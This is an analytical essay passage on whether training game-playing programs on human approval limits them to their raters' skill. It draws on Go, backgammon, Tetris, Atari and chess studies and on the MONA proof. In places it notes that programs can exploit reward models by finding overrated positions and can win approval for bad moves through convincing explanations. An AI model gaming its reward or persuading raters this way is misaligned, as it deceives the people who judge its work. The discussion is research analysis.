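Larger samples exist for a related question, how often professionals choose the move an engine would choose and how much it costs them when they do not. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. For each position they had the open-source program Leela Zero pick its own move, and they compared its estimates of the player's chance of winning after the two moves:

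Human–AI Gap = V(after the engine's move) − V(after the player's move)

Here V is Leela Zero's estimate. The gap is zero if the player found the engine's move and usually positive otherwise.

The average gap was 3.49 percentage points, but the median was only 1.68. A quarter of the moves lost the player more than 4.5 points. The gap was small in the opening, largest in the middle of the game, and small again towards the end. The team guesses that the middle game is hardest because the stones interact more, and that the end is easier because fewer sensible moves remain.

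The gap is based on Leela Zero's evaluation of its own choices, so it might partly measure resemblance to Leela Zero instead of quality. The team checked this by comparing winners with losers and found that winners had smaller gaps on average, so the gap does track good play to some extent, although the exact percentages depend on the engine.

A later and larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice.

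So professionals play something else about 60% of the time, but that doesn't mean they would condemn 60% of an engine's moves. These studies record what players chose without showing them the engine's alternative, and a professional might like KataGo's move as soon as they saw it. In many of the disagreements, the two moves are also nearly equal, and a difference of one percentage point is no reason to call either one bad.

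These average losses matter more when raters compare moves of similar strength. The two-point difference in the slack-move example is smaller than the 3.5 points a professional loses on an average move. Raters who lose that much will often rank two good moves in the wrong order, even if they rarely mistake a good move for a terrible one.

### What professionals learned, and from what

Go offers unusually good evidence of how raters can improve. The 2023 study found that the quality of professional play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and programs of similar strength became available in 2017. Players also began leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

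Before the engines, new moves had a poor record. Shin and colleagues marked the first move in each game that departed from all previously recorded sequences. In that period, these novel moves scored 0.61 lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After the engines arrived, other moves improved by 0.60 and novel moves improved by 0.52 more than that, which reduced the gap to about 0.09.

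A professional in 2015 who distrusted an unfamiliar opening move was therefore right on average, at least about moves that other humans played. The same habit would have misled that professional about AlphaGo's moves, because AlphaGo's departures from known openings were better founded. Raters from that period would have taught the program they were training a rule of thumb that was sound for human moves but much less reliable for its own.

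Players did more than memorise the engine's moves. The improvement also appeared among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in moves 21 to 50 (where the position is nearly always new), and in replies made just after an opponent had left the engine's line. Players seem to have learned something about judging positions, which a rater would need.

The 2020 study suggests that professionals learned this more from using engines themselves than from studying AlphaGo's games. Those games were public from March 2016, but the gap between professionals and the engine barely changed until October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs became available. It then narrowed markedly. AlphaGo's game records showed only the moves it had played, whereas the new programs let players try any alternative and see the engine's reply and the change in winning chances. Professionals on military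 service without access to these tools did not improve, which makes it less likely that something else in those years caused the improvement.

Song was probably right that players began to reconsider "bad" moves within days. But this willingness did not make them much better at telling which moves were good, because they needed to explore the consequences to do that.

Shin and colleagues also found that, up to March 2020, almost all of the improvement was in the first 50 moves. They saw no clear change from move 51 to move 140, where professionals' play was furthest from the engine's. Move 37 falls within the first 50 moves, where raters later learned a great deal.

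All of this learning also depended on engines trained on wins and losses. Professionals became better judges of openings because these engines could show them what happened after each move. The professionals could not have learned this way if every Go program in 2016 had been trained only on their approval.

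## The argument that approval holds a program near its raters' level

Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, described in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) how someone might have trained AlphaGo on approval and why he thought it would have failed. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In his thought experiment, people compare two Go positions and say which they prefer. A reward model learns from perhaps 100,000 such choices to reproduce the average preference, which Karpathy calls a "vibe check". AlphaGo then learns to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly.

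Karpathy gave two reasons why training a Go program on human approval would not have led anywhere interesting. First, people might like the wrong positions, since a position they like is not necessarily one that wins. Second, the program would soon find positions that are not good but that the reward model, the network trained to imitate the raters, scores very highly. Karpathy considered the second problem much worse. But it could arise even with perfect raters, because the fault is in the reward model, so only the first problem ties the program's strength to the raters' skill.

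In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue more generally that relying on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the program cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. In their example, an expert who judges a cake recipe in advance *prejudges* it, while a person who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty reports a consequence, which they call a *grounded* reward. They support the claim with reasoning and cite no experiment, and the word "usually" allows for exceptions.

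Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, applied the argument to move 37 and suggested that human evaluators might have given it a thumbs-down. Most of the experts commenting on the game were surprised and unsure about the move, though Kahn wrote that all of them were sure it was a mistake. The usual example for the argument is therefore weaker than he makes it.

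### What they have said since

In 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly trained a language model on real outcomes at scale in an open domain. This soon changed for tasks with checkable answers. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy described training on automatically checkable rewards, such as those in mathematics and programming puzzles, as the new major stage in building language models. In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, he credited such rewards with part of the dramatic progress in coding, because software tests give a clear pass or fail, which makes code much easier to judge explicitly than writing. He also credited coding's commercial value, which leads companies to put most of their effort into it.

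Karpathy has also become more critical of outcome rewards. "Reinforcement learning is terrible," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, because one result at the end raises the probability of every step that led to it, including the wrong turns. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reported that he considers reward functions unreliable and easy to game. He objects that outcome rewards are wasteful and invite cheating, but he also told Patel that this kind of training can discover solutions a human might never come up with.

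Silver and Sutton have started companies based on learning from experience. Investors valued Silver's Ineffable Intelligence at $5 billion in April 2026, and by September it had added six "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". Both men now have a financial interest in the argument, though this does not make it wrong.

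Much of what Silver and Sutton have said since concerns copying people rather than seeking their approval. Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying knowledge humans already have does not answer how AI can learn for itself (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). In *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Patel that language models mimic people, whereas a system that learns from experience tries things and sees what works: "No one has to tell you." A limit on copying need not apply to approval, since a rater can like a move she would not have played.

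### The argument as five steps

Neither Karpathy nor Silver and Sutton set out the argument in numbered steps, but it can be put this way:

1. Training makes a program favour the moves its raters score highly.
2. Raters score moves by their own understanding of the game.
3. Some of the best moves score badly on that understanding.
4. So the program never learns those moves.
5. So the program's playing strength stays near that of its raters.

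Training favours highly scored moves almost by definition, but raters can only score moves that the program proposes. AlphaGo's network for imitating human players gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. A program that drew its moves from that network would propose move 37 about once in 10,000 visits to the position, so raters would hardly ever see it. AlphaGo found the move by searching. A program trained on outcomes has the same difficulty, because it cannot win with a move it never tries, so this is not an argument against approval in particular.

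A professional could judge a move better by spending an hour on it, trying out variations on a board, or asking colleagues. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about training on approval, suggests going as far as prediction markets or entire research projects. This kind of help raises the level the program can reach but still leaves a limit, because its moves have to make sense to whoever is judging. If the helper is a Go engine that learned from wins and losses, the raters are also passing on knowledge that came from an outcome reward. Professionals learned to judge openings better from such engines after 2017.

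Raters might also approve of a move without understanding it. During the Lee Sedol match, Song Taegon described players as rethinking "bad" moves. A rater in that mood might approve of move 37 because AlphaGo played it, but she might also approve of AlphaGo's poor reply to Lee's move 78. Such trust allows raters to approve of good moves that surprise them, but it cannot teach a program to tell those moves from bad ones.

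Raters are also limited to their own understanding only if they judge before they see what happens, as in Silver and Sutton's recipe example. This is *foresight approval*, the only kind that the rest of the argument concerns.

### Whether the best moves score badly

The third step needs only some good moves that raters would mark down. The historical record contains few clear cases.

The poor record of new moves before strong engines existed is better evidence for the premise. That record gave raters good reason to distrust unfamiliar moves, including AlphaGo's, so the premise was probably true of openings in 2016. It is less true of the same openings now that professionals have studied with engines. If the ceiling depends on what raters understand, it rises as they learn.

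Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for a program trained by their method, because the foresight it involved surprised people. But a surprising move gets a low score only if it loses comparisons against its alternatives, as move 37 probably would have.

### Whether the program would never learn them

The two versions of the argument differ in what the experts judge. Silver and Sutton describe an expert who looks at an action and decides whether it is good. If she dislikes move 37, the program gets a low reward for playing it. Karpathy's raters compare positions, and his program learns to play moves that lead to positions they like. A rater who distrusts the shoulder hit on the fifth line might still like Black's position twenty moves later, with territory already secured and a row of stones facing the centre. The program could then learn to play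 a move its raters dislike, because they like the positions it leads to.

Showing raters later positions would work best for moves that pay off soon and visibly. Move 37 is a hard case, because a rater who saw the position twenty moves later would still have to estimate much of what will follow.

A reward model might also score a move higher than its raters would. If they often approve of central influence in other positions, the network may learn to score it highly and rate the shoulder hit higher too. But approval data can't test whether the network's generalisation is right and the raters are wrong. The same process could lead it to overrate central influence everywhere.

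The word "never" is also too strong because training usually penalizes moving away from the starting policy. With this penalty, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the move's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a move that scores one point below its rival becomes about 2.7 times less likely relative to it, but remains possible. This makes little difference in a match, because a program that plays its most likely move will still not choose the lower-scoring one. It is roughly true, then, that a program rated move by move will seldom play good moves that its raters reliably rank below the alternatives.

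### Missing some moves and playing well

A program that would never play move 37 can still outplay every one of its raters, because players also lose games by making ordinary mistakes. The conclusion about playing strength therefore does not follow. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 with play that struck Michael Redmond as too orthodox. The match shows that a program can beat a professional without looking original, but not how strong orthodox play can get, since Fan Hui was far from the strongest professional.

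The figures in the 2020 study of Korean professionals imply that the worst quarter of moves accounted for at least 43% of the winning chances players gave away. Large mistakes are easier to recognise than small ones, so professionals would probably notice many of them if they saw the better move alongside. A program that played like a professional but avoided those mistakes would be much stronger than its raters without ever playing a strange move.

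Missing move 37 alone would have done little harm, since KataGo rates several alternatives about as highly. To show that missing such moves leads to weak play, the argument must also assume that the moves raters misjudge account for most of the difference between the raters' play and much stronger play. Neither Karpathy nor Silver and Sutton give evidence for this.

### When approval guarantees an improvement

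An appendix to the paper by Farquhar and colleagues contains a proof that approval can produce a player at least as good as the rater. It uses a precise definition of approval. Take a position s and a possible move a, and let

Q(s, a) = the expected result if the program plays a in s and the rater plays on from there.

Suppose raters report this number exactly, and the program always plays the move with the highest Q. If V(s) is a player's expected result from position s, then for every position

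V_program(s) ≥ V_rater(s).

Suppose the program takes over a rater's game one move at a time. At first it chooses only the opening move, and the rater plays the rest. The program picks the move after which the rater does best, so the expected result is at least as good as with the rater's own choice. The same reasoning applies when the program also chooses the second move, whatever position the game has reached. Each further move the program takes over cannot lower the expected result either, so a program that chooses every move does at least as well as the rater.

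This is the policy improvement theorem, for which Farquhar and colleagues cite Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto. They describe imitating an expert as zero steps of improvement and training on this kind of approval as one step. In Go, the guarantee holds against an opponent whose strategy doesn't change. The rater would average 50% over the two colours against a copy of themselves, so the program must average at least 50% against that copy.

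A small example shows where the improvement comes from. In some position the rater considers three moves. If she plays on, A wins 55% of the time, B wins 52% and C wins 40%. C would win 70% with the right continuation, but she cannot find it. In her own games she plays A 60% of the time and B 40%, so she wins

0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 52% = 53.8%.

A program trained on accurate approval always plays A. If the rater took over after that move, she would win 55% of the time. The program gains 1.2 points by always choosing A, which she chooses only some of the time. It never plays C, because C's score is based on her playing the continuation.

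The program can improve on the rater at every move, so even gains as small as 1.2 percentage points add up. If the gains averaged half a percentage point over 75 moves, a program that replaced an evenly matched player would win 87.5% of its games instead of 50%, a lead of nearly 340 Elo points. One step of improvement could therefore take a program well beyond its raters, if they could judge moves that accurately.

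One step can miss the value of a move like C. Suppose C works only if followed by one particular move, which the rater never finds but after which she could win 70% of the time. If approval is accurate in every position, the program learns the follow-up. It still avoids C, because the approval for C assumes that the rater, not the program, plays the rest of the game. Recalculating the scores with the improved program playing instead raises C to 70% and makes it the best move.

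A program trained on wins and losses might also avoid C at first, because it would lose most games in which it tried the move without the continuation. But it bases its estimates on its own play, which improves with training. In *Eric Jang*, Patel describes AlphaGo's search as suggesting a strictly better action at every move. In practice a search can fail to find one, but AlphaGo Zero repeated the cycle of searching and learning over millions of games. When raters approve moves based on how they themselves would continue the game, this improvement stops after one step.

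Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a program trained on approval plays perfectly if the approval reflects perfect play from the next position onwards. A ceiling on the program's play therefore comes from the limits of the judge's knowledge, not from using the judge's scores as the reward.

### When the rater is wrong

No human knows her winning chances to the nearest point. Suppose the rater in the example thinks that A wins 53% and B wins 54%, underrating A by two points and overrating B by two. The program then always plays B and wins 52%, less than the 53.8% she wins herself. This can happen if she plays A by feel more than half the time but decides B is better when someone asks her to compare them.

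| How the move is chosen | Move | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| By the rater in her own games | A 60%, B 40% | 53.8% |
| By a program trained on accurate approval | A | 55% |
| By a program whose rater confuses A and B | B | 52% |
| By a program whose scores assume its own improved play | C | 70% |

The last row assumes that the program plays the rest of the game, and the others assume that the rater does.

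If raters can be wrong by up to ε points, they can reverse the order of any two moves less than 2ε apart. The program can then lose up to 2ε points on each move. With errors of two points over 75 moves, the worst case is a loss of 300 points, which makes the guarantee worthless. Real errors would not all favor the worse move, and a program might still gain on average. But errors of this size would be normal, given how much professionals lose on an average move.

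Choosing the move with the highest score makes the problem somewhat worse, because among ten moves of similar quality, the rater has usually overrated the one with the highest score. This does little harm when the moves really are similar, but much more when one of them is a blunder she has missed.

Inaccurate approval can still be useful. Farquhar and colleagues added random error to the approval in a simple computer puzzle about pushing a box into a hole. The program could still solve the puzzle, but the more error they added, the further ahead it had to look for itself. Go is much more complicated, so this result doesn't show how much error a Go program could tolerate.

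### Recognising a move that the rater could not find

Karpathy gives a reason to expect more from approval than his thought experiment suggests. He points out that most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick a good one from a few candidates. He calls this the generator-discriminator gap and thinks it helps explain why human feedback improves chatbots.

Many good moves in Go and chess are easier to check than to find. A forced checkmate in five moves can be hard to find, but once someone shows the moves, a fairly weak player can check that each defence fails. The same is true of many Go problems about capturing a group of stones. A program that proposed these moves could get approval from people who would never have found them.

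Farquhar and colleagues likewise argue that evaluating a plan is easier than producing it and carrying it out, so they think it will often be better for raters to estimate how useful a move is if the program also plays the moves that follow. In the example, C would get a score near 70% if the rater believed that the program could find the continuation. She might believe this if the program showed her the moves and she could follow them. The program would then play C, which it could not do under the kind of approval the theorem assumes.

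The size of this effect in professional Go is unknown. Professionals choose KataGo's move about 40% of the time. If we assume that they would recognise it as best in half of the remaining positions when they saw it beside their own choice, a program trained on their approval could play it 70% of the time.

The gap between judging and playing also depends on the type of move. It is widest when a rater can check a sequence to the end. It is narrowest when a move's merit lies in a vague advantage much later, because judging such a move takes much the same skill as choosing it. Move 37 was of this kind, so seeing the likely continuations would not have settled a professional's doubts.

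Letting the program explain itself also has a drawback, because the program then earns approval for being convincing as well as for being right. Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier to win approval for a bad action. Go players can test a variation on the board, but a general remark that a move "builds influence" is harder to test and could sway a rater whether or not it is true.

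### Many raters

Training can also combine the judgements of many people, whose mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each of several professionals picks the better of two moves 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. A program trained on the majority's choices can therefore choose better than any one of the professionals.

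A reward model does some of this averaging even when raters don't vote on each position. It learns from thousands of comparisons, so one tired rater's mistake has little effect. Karpathy's program would have had this benefit, since its reward model learns to agree with human judgement on average.

Averaging does not remove mistakes that raters share, and it can make them worse. Suppose a convention misleads professionals about a certain kind of move, so that each picks the better option only 40% of the time. Even if their choices are otherwise independent, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time, and a larger panel would be right even less often.

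The rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line is this kind of convention. Asking more professionals in 2016 would mostly have meant asking more people who had learned the same rule. A few players with unusual styles, perhaps including Takemiya, might have disagreed, but the majority would have outvoted them.

The argument therefore applies more to particular moves than to overall strength. A program trained on foresight approval will seldom play a good move if its raters, as a group, still prefer another after seeing everything the program can show them. It can still become stronger than any of them if they rank ordinary moves accurately enough and winning does not depend too often on the moves they misjudge.

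## Game programs that were trained on human judgement

The closest test of the argument comes from backgammon. Between 1987 and 1992 Gerald Tesauro, a researcher and strong player, trained networks first on his own judgement of moves and then on the results of games. Other researchers later trained programs on human judgement in Tetris, Atari games and chess. The hardest case for the argument is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which judged positions largely by rules that people had written.

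### One expert's opinion of backgammon moves

Backgammon players roll dice to race fifteen checkers each along a track of 24 points and off the board. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start, and two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. A player who finishes before the opponent has removed any checkers wins a *gammon*, which counts double. Each turn has 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so programs of the time could not look far ahead. Tesauro's early networks scored the available moves and played the one with the highest score, which meant their strength depended almost entirely on the judgement they had learned.

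In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1987), Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on a set of 3,202 positions. Tesauro scored moves in these positions from −100 (worst) to +100 (best). He could not score every legal move, so they left most of the unscored moves out of training and gave the rest random scores between −65 and +35, assuming that a move he had passed over was probably bad. Without the random scores, the network did much worse.

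The best network won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. It relied on a few ready-made features, such as the chance that the opponent would hit an exposed checker, and a similar network without them won only 41%. In another test, the researchers gave a network the same features that Gammontool used and trained it on Tesauro's ratings to weigh them. It beat Gammontool 54–46. The margin of error was three points, so this is only modest evidence that a network trained on ratings can weigh features better than a programmer can.

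One early version tended to pile checkers onto a point it already held, which Tesauro considered bad play. The mistake came from the network's inputs, not from his ratings. The researchers had used the same input for gaining a point and for adding checkers to it, so the network gave high scores to both. When they separated the two inputs, the network stopped piling up checkers. This is a small example of the problem that worried Karpathy most, a network that gives high scores to things its rater would dislike.

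The network then played 20 games against Tesauro and won 11. But it made serious mistakes in nine of them and was lucky to win five of those nine. Tesauro and Sejnowski estimated that it would win only 35–40% of games against experts in the long run.

A year later, Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* replaced scores with comparisons. He argued that scoring every alternative took too long and that experts do not naturally think in absolute scores. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and treated each move he chose as better than every legal alternative. The network had two identical halves that each reduced one position to a single number, and its output depended on the difference between the two numbers. The network therefore could not rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Today's reward models turn comparisons into scores in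 much the same way.

Trained on the same games, the comparison network did better than the older kind, with about 300 adjustable weights instead of 8,000:

| | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Tesauro on test positions from the largest category | 58% | 65% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% | 64% |
| Games won against Tesauro | About 35% | 42% |

The comparison network still lost to its rater, but this is weak evidence for a rater ceiling. It disagreed with Tesauro in about a third of those test positions, so it had not fully learned his judgement and might have played better if it had. Comparison training was also close to imitation, since the preferred move was always the one Tesauro had played. The scores he gave in 1987 were closer to an approval reward, although they were for moves in a prepared set of positions, not for moves the network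 chose in its own games.

Tesauro trained his next program, Neurogammon, on expert games and gave it a few hand-made features. It convincingly won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its play as strong intermediate level.

### The same network, trained on results

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, then trained networks by self-play. A network estimated the chance of winning from each position and played the move with the best estimate for whichever side was to move. After each move, the training procedure changed the network's weights by

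α (P(t+1) − P(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

P(t) is the estimate at step t, and ∇P(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate made at step k. If the estimated chance of winning rises after a move, the procedure raises the earlier estimates, and if it falls, the procedure lowers them. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The number α sets the size of each change, and λ controls how quickly the correction fades for older positions. Tesauro set λ to 0.7, so a change in the estimate at one step corrects the estimate from five steps earlier at 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of full strength.

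The self-play networks started with random weights and at first won about 1% of their games against Gammontool. Early games could last for thousands of moves. Tesauro expected little from training on whole games, but after 200,000 of them, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation, the best network played better than networks of the same design that he had trained on his own preferences in more than 15,000 positions. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, the conference version of the work, added a self-play network with Neurogammon's hand-made features.

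| What the network received | Trained on preferences, against Gammontool | Trained on results, against Gammontool | Results against preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board only | 59.4% | 66.2% | 55% |
| The board and hand-made features | 65% (Neurogammon) | 73% | Nearly 60% |

The network that learned from results without any features also matched Neurogammon over 10,000 games. Learning from results therefore improved play about as much as the features did.

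The board-only networks differed in more than their training signal. At 50 or more moves a game, 200,000 games of self-play contain at least 10 million positions, hundreds of times as many as Tesauro had labelled. The preference networks could also overfit their fixed set of examples, while self-play kept producing new ones. In addition, the preference networks were trained only on positions in which the two sides could still hit or block each other. Tesauro allowed for this in the Gammontool tests by letting Gammontool play both sides once a game became a pure race.

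The two networks' training positions also came from different sources. The network trained on Tesauro's preferences learned his style, which relied on blocking and led it into complicated positions that it evaluated poorly. The self-play network tended to run and attack directly, and it had trained on the positions that this style produced. Ratings of positions from the preference network's own games might have closed part of the gap. Christiano and colleagues later collected ratings in this way.

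A simpler experiment gives a better idea of how much the rater's skill mattered. In the last phase of a game, when both sides are only removing checkers, a computer can work out the best move exactly. A person can usually find it easily too, since taking off as many checkers as possible is nearly always right. Tesauro trained some networks on about 1,700 of his preferences in such positions, and others on the results of self-play games. When tested against the exact answers, the self-play networks reached about the same level as the networks trained on his preferences, but needed more internal units to do so. Training on results brought no clear advantage where the rater was nearly always right.

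In the full game, agreement with the expert was a poor measure of strength. Tesauro tested the preference networks and the self-play networks on 500 positions, counting his own choice as correct. The preference networks agreed with him more often, but the best of them lost to the best self-play network.

The self-play networks also showed that a program can choose good moves even when its estimates of winning chances are inaccurate. Their estimates were typically off by about ten percentage points, while the best move was often less than one point better than the alternatives. Similar positions had similar errors, which cancelled out when the networks compared moves. In an example of Tesauro's, the better of two moves wins 84.6% of the time and the other wins 84.0%. A network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 71.9% and 62.1% picks the right move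 even though its errors are larger.

Human raters may benefit in the same way. A Go professional who overrates central influence by five points everywhere would still correctly rank two positions with equal amounts of it. When errors cancel like this, misjudging each move by two points is less harmful than in the worst case. But errors cancel less when the positions differ, so this would help least with an unusual move such as a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

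### How backgammon experts changed their minds

TD-Gammon was the self-play program with Neurogammon's features. In an all-day match, an early version won 13 of 31 games against Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion. Tesauro's 1995 article gives the later record, in points:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Points lost in total | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie and two other top players | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
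| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

With so few games and so much luck, the last result could easily have gone the other way. Versions 2.0 and later also looked a little further ahead, so the improvement did not come from training alone. Expert opinion is better evidence of the program's strength. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players, a level Neurogammon never came close to. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of its games and said its positional judgement was "far better than mine".

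TD-Gammon also changed how people opened the game. For about 30 years, experts with a first roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to *slot*, moving one checker to their own five-point. The opponent might hit it, but if not, the player had a good chance of securing a valuable point. TD-Gammon rated it better to *split*, using the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. After Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting and did well with it. By 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

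This looks like a clear case of a program correcting its human judges, but they had been right about one of the three rolls. In *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, the stronger program GNU Backgammon played each option to the end 46,656 times. The figures are the average number of points a player can expect to win, without the doubling cube that players use to raise the stakes:

| Roll | Slotting | Splitting | Better play |
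|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slotting, by 0.0043 |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Splitting, by 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Splitting, by 0.0087 |

The random error in each figure is below 0.001, so the order is probably right for this program's style of play. *Opening at 4 away*, the opening book of another strong program, eXtreme Gammon, also puts slotting slightly ahead with a 2-1 at one match score. Keith wrote in *Backgammon Openings* (2006) that most experts had by then gone back to slotting with this roll, and that the gap for 4-1 had been shrinking as programs improved.

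The experts had deferred too much to TD-Gammon. Had they been rating another program's moves in 1995, they would have marked down a good play with a 2-1 because a stronger player rated it lower. The harm would have been tiny, since all these differences are below a hundredth of a point.

A move from the 1988 World Cup final involves a much larger difference. Joe Sylvester, the highest-rated player in the world, rolled double fours and made what looked like the obvious play. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended moving two of the checkers from the far side of the board instead, which it rated nearly a tenth of a point better by its own analysis. Most experts came to agree. Apparently none of them had thought of the better play in 1988, so they had not condemned it. If an approval-trained program had proposed it, they would at least have had to compare the two.

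Later backgammon programs kept to neural networks. *Wiggins’s Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* names eXtreme Gammon as the strongest in a 2010 comparison.

### Tetris by button press

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had ordinary people rate a program's moves in Tetris, a game in which shapes made of four blocks fall into a grid and every row that the player fills disappears. Nine trainers, four of them with no background in computer science, watched the program place each piece and signalled whether they approved. The program learned to predict their signals from how a placement changed 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes. It then chose the placement with the highest predicted approval.

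TAMER did not add up approval over future moves, because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already considered the consequences of a placement when judging it. The trainers' approval was therefore based almost entirely on foresight, though an occasional trainer may have reacted to how the game developed.

By their third game, the programs were clearing an average of 66 lines. Among the programs that learned from the game's own score, Knox and Stone found only one that came close so early. It cleared about 42 lines in its third game but had lost that ability by its fifth. Several others eventually cleared far more. One cleared 3,183 lines after 1,500 games, another 348,895 after 5,000, and a third 586,103 after 3,000.

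This is the largest gap between approval and outcome training in any of these experiments. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further, but Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method was responsible for the gap. It made small corrections of a fixed size after each signal. Programs that learned from the score in a similar step-by-step way also did badly at Tetris. The highest-scoring programs tried out whole strategies over many games and kept the best.

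Later work supports their suspicion. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010), Knox and Stone reported informally that an improved version, which still learned from a person pressing buttons, played five to ten times as well. That would be roughly 330 to 660 lines, so the trainers' knowledge was not what had limited the earlier program to 66. Even 660 lines is about a thousandth of the best score, though. The published results do not include the trainers' own Tetris scores, so it is unclear whether any of these programs outplayed its trainer.

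Even so, Knox and Stone (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009) expected the information a teacher provides to limit performance. They also tried a simpler task in which a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley. For the first five attempts, programs that learned from approval did better than a well-tuned program that learned from how long it took to get out. After that, the two were about equal. The researchers suggested using approval for fast early learning and the task's own reward for fine-tuning. AlphaGo used human games and self-play in roughly this way, although it imitated the human moves instead of learning from approval.

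### Programs that beat their trainers at bowling

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple formula with a deep neural network and applied the method to the Atari game Bowling. The player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh program for 15 minutes.

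Six of the nine programs outscored their trainers, and the other three matched them. On average, the programs passed their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after fifteen. Two leading methods that learned from the game's score made no progress in that time. Even after days of training, such methods had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, probably because it is hard to tell from the score which actions led to it.

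These results contradict the simple claim that a program cannot play better than the people who rate it. The trainers could recognise a good throw but had trouble repeating it, whereas a program can repeat an action exactly. But two games are a small sample of anyone's ability, especially a beginner's. The trainers also needed little insight to judge a throw, because they could see the pins fall. The method applied each feedback signal to actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, so the trainers may have given some of their feedback after seeing the result. A professional judging move 37 could not see its result so soon.

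### Atari games from short clips

Christiano and colleagues used a larger version of the same idea on seven Atari games. Their contractors read only a sentence or two about the task, and nobody taught them to play the games well. They usually took three to five seconds to compare two clips. The programs were trained on about 5,500 human comparisons per game, without access to the score.

Enduro, a driving game, gave the best result. A program that learns from the score has to overtake other cars to earn points, and it rarely manages that with random moves. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, so the program trained on their preferences could start learning before it first overtook a car. It did better than the same kind of program trained on the true score.

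The method did less well in other games. In Q*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its cubes, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Short clips of the game are confusing and may have been hard to judge. The team also generated comparisons automatically from the true score, to separate human error from the limits of the method. Programs trained on these automatic comparisons matched or nearly matched programs trained directly on the score in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human comparisons were usually about as useful as the automatic ones, or slightly less so.

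The shortfall in Breakout and Space Invaders appeared even when the judge made no mistakes about the score in the clips, so it must have come from something else, such as the small number of comparisons, the short clips or the reward model. The gap between approval-trained and score-trained play therefore does not directly measure how much raters misjudge.

Since then, researchers have used the method mostly for language models, where no score exists. They have had less reason to develop it for games, because the rules already provide a reward.

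### Learning chess from notes and commentary

Chess annotators have produced a large stock of ratings that were not intended for computers. They mark strong moves with an exclamation mark and mistakes with a question mark, and use other symbols to show which side stands better. In *On Learning from Game Annotations* (2015), Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz converted these marks into preferences between moves and between positions. They used those preferences to set the weights of a chess program's evaluation function, the formula that scores positions.

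The learned weights produced a working program, but it was not quite as good as the original, whose weights the programmer had tuned by hand. Wirth and Fürnkranz blamed the choice of positions. Annotators comment on what is interesting and rarely say that losing a queen for nothing is bad, so a program that learns only from their marks has trouble with the most basic facts about the game. A Go program trained on expert approval would have the same trouble if it used the published commentaries on AlphaGo's games, but not if raters judged positions picked at random.

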